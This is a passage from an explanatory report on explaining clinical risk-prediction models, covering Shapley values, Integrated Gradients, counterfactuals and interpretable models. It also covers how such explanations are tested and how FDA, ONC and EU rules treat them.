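| This patient's log-odds | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| This patient's risk | 18% | 18% |

The model, the patient and the risk are the same in both columns, but oxygen contributes nothing in the second. Both attributions are correct. The first compares the patient with someone who is well, and the second with someone who already needs oxygen. A nurse who saw only the second could wrongly conclude that the model does not use oxygen.

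The attributions in the first column describe the model's calculation, which reflects the readings that tend to accompany deterioration, whether or not they cause it. Oxygen has a positive weight because staff give it to people who are already ill. Stopping it would lower the log-odds to −2.0 and the predicted risk to 12%, but it could kill the patient. Similarly, a drug that slows the heart would lower the score of a patient who is bleeding without stopping the bleeding.

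In more complex models, changing a listed value may not lower the score. Suppose a decision tree adds the same risk whether a patient is breathing fast, on oxygen, or both. If both are true, correcting only one does not lower the score.

### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Most clinicians would rather see percentage points than log-odds, but the conversion creates a problem. The patient's risk is 16.4 points above the reference, and the share due to faster breathing depends on which other inputs have already changed:

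| Already changed | Risk before adding faster breathing | Risk after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 5.7% | 3.9 |
| Pulse | 3.9% | 11.9% | 8.0 |
| Oxygen | 2.9% | 9.1% | 6.2 |
| Pulse and oxygen | 6.3% | 18.2% | 11.9 |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging each input's effect over every possible order. Three inputs can go in six orders. Breathing comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the pulse in one and second after oxygen in one. The average rise from adding breathing is about 7.7 points. The same calculation gives 5.3 points for the pulse and 3.4 for oxygen, and the three averages add up to 16.4.

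With three inputs, this takes eight predictions, one for each combination of changed and unchanged inputs, but with the EDI's 31 inputs it would take more than two billion. The usual software, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. In *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, the shortcut for tree models took less than a hundredth of a second on average, compared with about seven seconds for the general version. This speed matters when a hospital rescores every patient several times an hour.

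Integrated Gradients is an alternative for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It starts with a baseline patient and moves all the inputs together, in small steps, towards the real patient's values. At each step, the software measures the slope, or how much the prediction would change with a tiny change in each input. Then, for each input:

attribution = (patient's value − baseline value) × average slope along the path

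For the invented patient, Integrated Gradients gives 7.9 points for breathing, 5.3 for the pulse and 3.3 for oxygen. Apart from rounding, the total is the same as for the Shapley values, but the shares differ slightly. Neither set is more correct, because the two methods use different rules to divide the total. Integrated Gradients also has to include impossible patients in its calculation, such as one who is half on oxygen.

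*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain a neural network that predicts death or ICU transfer within 24 hours. The baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen past cases. In one example, the percentage of oxygen the patient was breathing 25.8 hours after admission had an attribution 4.5 standard deviations above the average for all inputs and times. This was the most influential reading, but an attribution expressed in standard deviations doesn't show how many points of risk the reading added.

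### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have brought the score below the alert threshold. Suppose the invented patient's hospital sends an alert at a risk of 8%, as Kaiser does. The risk would still be 9.1% if the patient's pulse were normal, and 11.9% if the patient were not receiving oxygen. It would be 6.3% if the patient's breathing were normal, so the shortest counterfactual is that normal breathing would have prevented the alert.

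Brown and colleagues produced counterfactuals with a method called CoMTE, which replaces some of a patient's readings with readings from other patients' records and searches for the fewest replacements that bring the prediction below the threshold. In their example, this took a lower heart rate, a slower breathing rate, less oxygen and a higher systolic pressure, all at once. Each substituted value is possible because it comes from a real record, but the combination may not be. Readers could also easily mistake a counterfactual for a treatment plan, and giving this patient less oxygen would be dangerous.

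A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the score above the threshold whatever the other inputs are. For the invented patient, fast breathing and a fast pulse give a risk of 11.9% even without oxygen, so they form a rule. Fast breathing and oxygen give 9.1% even without a fast pulse, which is also above the threshold, so they form a second rule. Software that displayed only one of these rules would leave out an input, either oxygen or pulse, that the other rule depends on.

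Anchors, the method Brown and colleagues used, looks for conditions under which the alert is likely to persist even if other inputs change. In their example, the conditions were inhaled oxygen above the 21% in ordinary air, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and, about five hours earlier, a lactate above 1.4. This rule included lactate, which the counterfactual left out, but not blood pressure. Clinicians could reasonably want both explanations, since the counterfactual shows what would cancel the alert and the rule shows what is enough to sustain it.

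### An early explained model from Denmark

In *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (2020), Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues present xAI-EWS, one of the earlier deterioration models with explanations as part of the design. It predicts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury from the past 24 hours of a patient's record. They developed it on 163,050 admissions of residents of four Danish municipalities. Emergency doctors limited the inputs to 27 laboratory results and six vital signs so that they could discuss the explanations with the engineers, even if more inputs would have made the model more accurate.

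The AUROC for predicting sepsis was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much further, from 0.43 at onset to 0.08 a day earlier, and random guessing would score about 0.02. The earliest predictions, which gave doctors the most time to act, were therefore mostly false alarms.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. To explain a score, xAI-EWS works backwards through the layers using deep Taylor decomposition. It divides the final score among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues until it reaches the patient's readings. The shares of all the readings add up to the final score.

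For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76%, the readings that contributed most to the prediction were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and a low level of albumin, a blood protein. The display showed each reading as a dot, with larger dots for larger contributions. The breathing rate and pulse had not risen much before the prediction, but their latest dots were larger because the model gave recent values more weight.

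To keep the display simple, Lauritsen and colleagues passed back only positive contributions, so a doctor can see what raised the risk but not what lowered it, such as a normal lactate. They tested the explanations only by having emergency doctors inspect them and judge their quality.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Doctors can still find serious faults by inspection. The best-known example comes from a large US project in the mid-1990s, which tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

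The project also tried a method that produced a model made up of rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Because of this intervention bias, a model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have picked patients who had survived only because they were treated in hospital.

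The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients. But they had found it only because the rules were readable, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they had received intensive treatment. The project therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

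Caruana and colleagues returned to these data with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It replaces the straight lines of logistic regression with curves, and adds terms for some pairs of inputs:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve a doctor can look at, and each g is a coloured grid. The model had 46 curves and 10 grids. In a test on 4,352 patients, its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was also as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks.

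The new model reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier care and more of it. The heart rate curve showed a problem with the data. The stored value was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured the pulse or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

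A developer can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it does not raise or lower predictions overall, because each term averages zero across the training patients. The records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate how much the redrawn term should raise the risk, so an expert has to choose the amount.

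The asthma example is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern before anyone uses the model. But to recognize that the pattern was wrong, someone had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. A reader could easily accept an equally false pattern that fit medical expectations. A post hoc attribution might also have revealed the asthma effect if someone had thought to look at patients with asthma.

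### A readable model with 4,000 terms

Caruana and colleagues also built a model of the same type to predict readmission within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823, of whom about 9% were readmitted. Its AUROC was 0.783, better than logistic regression (0.752) and almost the same as boosted trees (0.784), so choosing a readable model for this outcome sacrificed almost no accuracy.

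The model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers looked at individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each raised that patient's risk. The first patient had a 93% predicted risk, and the top four terms were all counts of hospital visits, including 19 admissions in the past year. The next two were large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The second patient had the same predicted risk, but the top six terms were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a treatment for nausea. The researchers inferred that this patient had a cancer that was not responding well.

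The second patient's six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Going from the average risk to 93% requires adding about 4.9 to the log-odds, so the top six reasons account for less than a third of the increase. The proportion is similar for the first patient. A short list of reasons can therefore omit most of what produced the score, even when every term is exact.

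The third patient had an ordinary 9% risk, and the largest term added only 0.07. Software that always displays the top reasons will show some even for a patient like this, although there is nothing unusual to explain.

Readable models can also predict deterioration. *EventScore* (Hammoud, Prasanna and colleagues, 2021) automates the kind of chart that NEWS uses. It divides each reading into ranges chosen from the data, then uses logistic regression to weight or drop each range. In intensive care records, EventScore predicted death with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.866 for ordinary logistic regression. It also outperformed two points-based scores, MEWS and qSOFA, at predicting deaths, ventilation and ICU transfers. These are fairly weak baselines, so the results don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing EventScore over boosted trees.

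### Testing an explanation

Few developers test their explanations as thoroughly as their predictions. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, found that most studies claiming explainability did not measure the quality of the explanations. Those that did usually asked only the clinicians on their own team.

Asking clinicians whether an explanation makes sense mainly tests its plausibility. An explanation that cites fast breathing and a fast pulse will look sensible to a doctor whether or not the model used those inputs. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. The asthma term had perfect fidelity but was medically wrong, so plausibility and fidelity need separate tests. One way to test fidelity is to replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check that the prediction changes more than when other inputs are replaced.

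A third property is stability, which means that an explanation should not change much if a reading changes slightly or developers retrain the same model. The study that timed SHAP also compared its robustness with that of LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. On a scale where lower is better, SHAP scored 96 and LIME 187 for one boosted model, and SHAP also did better for every other model type. The models in that study classified older adults by cognitive health, so the figures may not carry over to ward patients.

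The most relevant test comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used models that predict whether a patient at a Brisbane hospital will set off a "red flag" alarm within eight hours. The hospital's system records which vital sign sets off each alarm, so the researchers had something to check the explanations against. For every correct prediction, they compared the top input in the explanation with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm:

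| Model and explanation method | Top input matched the trigger | Top input was administrative |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

The administrative inputs were mostly the patient's length of stay, which can't trigger an alarm. When those cases were excluded, all three combinations matched 75% to 80% of the time. Brankovic and colleagues at first took this as a sign that the explanations were potentially reliable. The final version of the study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help developers find faults in a model. The later conclusion is safer because the 75% to 80% figure excludes cases in which the explanation was least useful to a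 nurse.

An explanation can be correct despite a mismatch. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, SHAP was right to put it first. The test measures whether the model and the explanation together identify the coming problem, which is what a nurse would want to know, but it can't distinguish a bad explanation from a model with unhelpful inputs. The figures would also be more informative alongside those for a simple guess. If low oxygen caused half the alarms, software that always listed oxygen would match 50% of the time.

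### When explanations disagree

Brankovic and colleagues also checked how often the methods agreed about the same patient. For deterioration, they report that the methods agreed on the top input in 84% of cases, the top two in 20% and the top three in less than 3%. For a model of readmission to a children's hospital, the figures were 55% for the top input and less than 1% for the top two. A screen that lists three reasons would therefore nearly always look different if the hospital changed its explanation method.

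The 84% is hard to reconcile with the table. If SHAP ranked an administrative input first for 37% of the boosted trees' predictions, and deep Taylor decomposition did so for only 2.7% of the neural network's, then on the same set of patients the two methods could agree for at most about two thirds. The researchers may have used a different set of patients for each figure.

Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. A patient with failing lungs may have a fast breathing rate, low oxygen saturation and a high oxygen flow, and a doctor would respond in much the same way whichever of the three an explanation highlighted. But such correlated inputs also cause errors, because the software that calculates a Shapley value may combine one patient's very low oxygen saturation with the reference patient's normal breathing, a combination that was rare in the model's training data. In *Elucidating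 Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues add missing and faulty data as further causes. They also note that different models can rely on different inputs, so explanations of two models can differ and both be right.

Disagreement between two explanation methods is more serious when both are explaining the same prediction from the same model. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) call this the disagreement problem in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. In their example from the Queensland deterioration software, two methods each listed three reasons for a correct alert. The first method's top reason was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that vital sign at all. Most of the clinicians they interviewed were not very concerned about such disagreements, as long as the alert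 was right.

Studies of other predictions have found even less agreement. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Permutation importance shuffles one input among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses, so it isn't surprising that its ranking differs from those of methods that divide up a predicted risk. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes how Stenwig and colleagues compared several models that predict death in intensive care. The importance of individual inputs varied considerably between the models and in several cases contradicted medical theory.

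Researchers can't settle such disagreements by choosing the explanation that doctors find most convincing, because that would hide faults like the asthma pattern. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* lists 14 items that developers should report about their explanations. Reporting them would at least show readers what the developers had tested.

### Predicting the treatment

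Even a faithful and stable explanation may not tell a doctor what to do. Pulick and colleagues built models to predict which of 10 treatments each patient needed, using stays in which their chart reviewers had confirmed a deterioration. They trained the models on data from three health systems and tested them on 622 patients at a fourth.

A model trained on the treatments recorded in hospital data would copy doctors' habits, including their mistakes. The reviewers therefore read the notes from before and after each alert and decided which treatments were lifesaving, including any the patient died before receiving. The researchers also left treatments out of the models' inputs so that predictions could not rely on what doctors had already started.

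| Treatment | Average AUROC of the models | Patients needing it who had received it in the 48 hours before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for abnormal heart rhythm | 0.87 | 77% |
| Blood transfusion | 0.82 | 30% |
| Antibiotics and similar drugs | 0.79 | 67% |
| Rapid extra fluid | 0.72 | 39% |
| Diuretics | 0.70 | 57% |
| Drugs to support blood pressure or the heart | 0.67 | 8% |

The models were best at predicting the need for heart rhythm drugs, which most of the patients had already received. They were much worse at predicting the need for drugs to support blood pressure or the heart. Almost none of the patients had received these drugs, and an early suggestion could have helped most here. Transfusion is more promising, because the predictions were fairly accurate and 70% of the patients who needed a transfusion had not received one in the previous two days.

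The models would probably work less well on a ward than in these tests. Pulick and colleagues tested them only on patients who were deteriorating, but eCART also flags stable patients. Suggesting treatments for stable patients could do harm. The researchers also have not shown that doctors who see the suggestions treat patients sooner or better.

Treatment suggestions need the same checks as risk scores. Pulick and colleagues used SHAP to see which inputs their models relied on. For antibiotics, the main inputs were temperature, white blood cell count, heart rate and lactate, as a doctor would expect. For diuretics, much of the relevant evidence comes from chest X-rays and physical signs of excess fluid, which the models did not include. A doctor who has examined the patient and seen the X-ray therefore has better evidence than the model for deciding whether to give fluid or remove it.

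## Why explanation is demanded: arguments, objections and legal rules

People who call for explainable software may want an explanation of a single prediction, such as a message that a patient's fast breathing raised the score. They may also want disclosure, which is information about the model's inputs, training data and test results. Disclosure is the same for every patient and doesn't have to arrive with the alert. A hospital can have either without the other. For example, RWJBarnabas's response team gets a reason with each EDI alert, but hospitals first adopted the EDI with little disclosure from Epic.

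Supporters of explanation argue that it lets staff catch errors and see what to do next, lets the person responsible for a decision justify it, and lets patients and hospitals contest or audit a score. Some of these aims require disclosure rather than explanation.

### Catching the model's errors

Every score is wrong about some patients. The clinician often has information that the software lacks, for example that a patient with a fast pulse has just walked back from the bathroom. If the alert lists the inputs behind it, she can compare them with what she knows and dismiss a warning based on a misleading reading. Decisions that use both her judgment and the score should then be wrong less often than decisions based on either alone.

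For this to work, explanations have to help staff tell false alerts from true ones, which is harder than making staff more sceptical. In the earlier example, 1,000 ward patients produced 18 true alerts and 97 false ones, a net benefit of about 7 per 1,000 for a clinician who would act at a 10% risk. If explanations led nurses to dismiss 40 of the false alerts and two of the true ones, the net benefit would rise to nearly 10 (16 − 57/9). If they dismissed the same 40 false alerts but six of the true ones, it would fall below 6 (12 − 57/9), which is worse than having no explanations.

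Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that current methods can help in this way. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they discuss heat maps that mark the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model. The map shows where the important pixels are but not whether the model used them sensibly. The doctor has to judge that, and may assume that the model found whatever the doctor would have looked for. A list of reasons shown with an alert on a ward has the same problem, because "fast breathing" can appear on a false alert as easily as on a true one. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

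Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues add a second objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Developers commonly produce post hoc explanations by fitting a simpler model to imitate the original model. The two models can agree on a patient's risk for different reasons, so a clinician may read a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the original score. Explanation methods often disagree with each other, which suggests that this happens in practice.

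*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, had already drawn a different conclusion from the same weakness. If a simple explanation always matched the complex model, the hospital could use the explanation as its model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models, whose calculations are the explanation. She also argues that complex models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data such as laboratory results. Her objection to explanations is weaker against Shapley values, which divide the model's actual prediction among its inputs instead of imitating the model, although they too leave out most of how it works.

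For readmission, the evidence supports Rudin's argument. The interpretable model that Caruana and colleagues built was almost exactly as accurate as boosted trees. The evidence for deterioration is less clear. eCART was much more accurate than NEWS at Yale, but the study didn't include an interpretable model fitted to the same records and inputs, which a fair test would need. Interpretable models also don't close the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues describe, since someone still has to recognise a false pattern such as the one for asthma.

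Staff can catch some errors without an explanation of the model. If the screen shows the latest readings and when they were taken, a nurse can spot an outdated or impossible value without knowing how much it raised the score.

### Deciding what to do next

An alert helps a patient only if someone changes the patient's care in response. Patients with the same score can need opposite treatments, such as extra fluid or a drug that removes fluid. A clinician who knows why the score is high should therefore choose the right treatment sooner.

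An attribution shows why a patient's score is high, but not why the patient is ill. Fast breathing, for example, may raise the score, but it can come from pneumonia, a clot in the lung, excess fluid or pain, and a doctor would notice it on arrival anyway.

A more modest argument for explanations is that they help staff decide what to check first. Falling blood pressure suggests checking for bleeding or infection, and a rising need for oxygen suggests starting with the lungs. Some alerts come only just before the patient deteriorates, so saving a few minutes could matter. But a plain list of the patient's abnormal readings might save as much time, and it would be easier to produce and harder to misread.

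Clinicians who want treatment advice need a model that predicts the effect of a treatment, or at least which treatment the patient needs. Kaiser's benefit score is meant to predict the effect of its readmission programme, and the models by Pulick and colleagues are meant to predict which treatment a patient needs. If trials showed that patients did better when staff followed such a model, it would be useful even if nobody could explain its individual recommendations.

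### Justifying a decision

Clinicians are accountable to patients, colleagues and sometimes courts for their decisions, so they have to be able to give reasons for them. A doctor who acts on an unexplained risk score can give no reason beyond the score, and has in effect passed the decision to software that nobody can hold responsible.

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a good reason doesn't have to describe how something works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors can justify both drugs with evidence that they work. London also warns that medicine's theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart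 attack, because these heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. London concludes that tested accuracy should come before explanation.

The comparison with drugs sets a standard that few deterioration scores meet. Drug trials measure patient outcomes, whereas an AUROC calculated from old records measures only how well a score ranks patients by risk. Randomised trials of alerts are scarce, and their results conflict. Unlike a drug's composition, a score's accuracy can also vary between hospitals. London limits his claim to systems validated for a particular use. His argument therefore depends on developers disclosing their test results, since doctors can't cite results that are kept private.

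The strength of justification needed also depends on the action. A nurse can reasonably visit a patient because of an alert that is right one time in six, since a visit does little harm, but such an alert alone should not lead anyone to start a powerful drug. By that stage a doctor has normally examined the patient and can cite the findings, which are better reasons than the model's weights. Low scores are a harder case, because if staff put off seeing a patient whose risk the software rated as low, they have no examination to cite and the unexplained score may be their only reason.

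### Contesting and auditing a score

Patients rarely know that a hospital has scored them, but the hospital can use a readmission score to decide whether a nurse phones them after discharge. People should be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and hospitals should be able to check whether software is unfair to some groups. Both are difficult if only the vendor knows how the software produces its scores.

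The best-known unfair score came from an algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their health care costs. Explaining its individual predictions would not have exposed its bias against Black patients, because even faithful explanations would have listed reasonable-looking factors such as past spending and diagnoses. To find the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores, the patients' later health and the knowledge that the model predicted costs. The Michigan team that tested Epic's first sepsis model also did not need explanations of individual alerts.

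This is a good objection about audits, but an audit of a whole population can't help one patient whose record is wrong. For example, a woman may have had both of last year's admissions at a hospital in a different health system. The HOSPITAL score gives points for past admissions, so a planner who sees only local records will score her too low. She could correct the mistake if she knew every input the planner had used and the score the programme required. A list of the top reasons for her score would be less useful, because the missing admissions would not be on it.

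Nobody can contest a deterioration alert in the minutes when it matters. But a family may ask months later why no alert went off, and the hospital can answer properly only if it has stored the patient's score, the readings available at the time and the software version.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless an exception applies. Congress created an exception for some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it interprets the exception in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and corrected on January 29. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

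1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a discharge summary.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

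For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output include relevant information about the individual patient and show which data are missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply however complex the model is and whether or not it is proprietary.

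One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer told doctors that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA still counts it as a device, because doctors can't see exactly which information the software considered, how the developer divided and balanced the data, or which variables mattered most for a recommendation.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, so the test gives developers a reason to explain their products without requiring them to. Developers of urgent alerts don't have this incentive, because the FDA considers a clinician making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for an alert, however well the software presents it. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says increases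 when people have to act quickly.

Several of the guidance's examples are close to the tools that hospitals use for deterioration and readmission:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff to deterioration using hourly oxygen and heart rate readings | Device |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff | Device |
| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |
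| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |

The deterioration example fails all four criteria. It fails the first because the FDA regards hourly readings as a pattern. Vital signs from separate routine checks generally don't count as a pattern, so a score based on a single set of readings might pass the first criterion, but it would still fail the fourth if it sent urgent alerts. By that reasoning, software that calculates NEWS2 and alerts a response team would also be a device, although the guidance doesn't mention NEWS2. The FDA's concern about time is less convincing for NEWS2, since a nurse can check its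 seven small numbers in well under a minute.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington adds that moving the limit from the third criterion to the fourth left the agency's overall approach unchanged. Kaiser's alerts may be a borderline case, because they give about 12 hours' warning and do not require an immediate response. The 24-hour cardiovascular example suggests that the FDA would regulate them anyway.

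The guidance has no example of a 30-day readmission score. A planner who reads a LACE score before discharge has time to review it and can see where every point came from, so LACE is more like the lung transplant example. The table lists software that follows heart failure patients at home and predicts their next admission as a device. A score such as Epic's readmission model, which lists its main inputs but is much harder to check, falls between these cases. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA or a court could take a different view of a particular product.

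Most moderate-risk device software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared eCART this way in 2024. Clearance requires neither a trial showing fewer deaths nor a reason for each score. For urgent alerts, US device law therefore comes close to London's view that testing can substitute for explanation, but the tests it requires are much weaker than the drug trials he has in mind. Hospitals adopted many scores before the FDA's position was clear. Hundreds were already using Epic's sepsis model in 2021, a year before FDA guidance first listed sepsis alerts among its examples of devices.

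### The end of the US model card

Separate federal rules deal with disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. This "model card" covers who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, known risks, training data and validation results, and plans for monitoring it. Developers also have to assess and manage the tool's risks.

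Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that these duties apply when the tool comes as part of certified software. They therefore cover the EDI and Epic's sepsis and readmission models, but not a model that a hospital built for itself, as Duke did. They cover eCART only if the company that supplies the health record also supplies it. The definition in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) includes models that "derive relationships from training or example data". LACE seems to qualify, since researchers fitted it to patient records. NEWS2 is harder to classify, because experts adjusted its points by clinical opinion.

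The model card requirements end on December 28, 2026. ONC published HTI-5, the rule that removes them, on October 28, and the Government Accountability Office confirms both dates in its report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes the display of the 31 facts, the risk management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it still removed the model card requirements.

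Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software.

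ONC is probably right that the cards are of little use at the bedside. A nurse responding to an alert does not need to know who funded the model. But this shows only that disclosure is a poor substitute for explanation. A committee deciding whether to buy a score still needs to know which patients the developers tested it on, and so does a doctor who wants to justify using it in the way London describes. If clinicians seldom open the cards, ONC could have kept the disclosure and dropped only the requirement to display it to them.

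Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap, because a readmission score that isn't a device gets no FDA review. The main federal protection left is the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital can't do this without knowing the inputs. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms.

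### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for both disclosure and explanation, but its main duties for these tools do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

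The 2028 date will apply to most commercial deterioration scores. EU law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A device that needs this assessment and uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act. A score that a hospital develops for its own patients may be exempt, because device law lets hospitals make some devices for internal use without an outside assessment. NEWS2 is probably not AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would stop most of the Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices.

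Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and data requirements. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical features that help explain the output. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige developers to attach reasons to every alert.

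Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The FDA cites the same bias as a reason to regulate urgent alerts as devices, whereas the EU expects the developer's design and the hospital's training to counter it. Neither approach guarantees that a nurse will have time to question a score.

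Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, so a patient could ask how such a system contributed to a long wait, but it doesn't include ward deterioration scores. It also lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including health care. This might cover a public hospital that used a readmission score to choose patients for a follow-up programme, though the hospital could argue that missing a few phone calls is not a significant effect. The person is entitled to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less detailed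 than a list of attributions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people, including patients, a narrower right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the software had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by showing how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A ward alert that a nurse checks before acting would normally fall outside this right. A European hospital that let software enrol patients in a follow-up programme automatically, as Kaiser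 does in California, would have more reason to prepare such explanations.

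## What clinicians do with explanations: interviews, field studies and experiments

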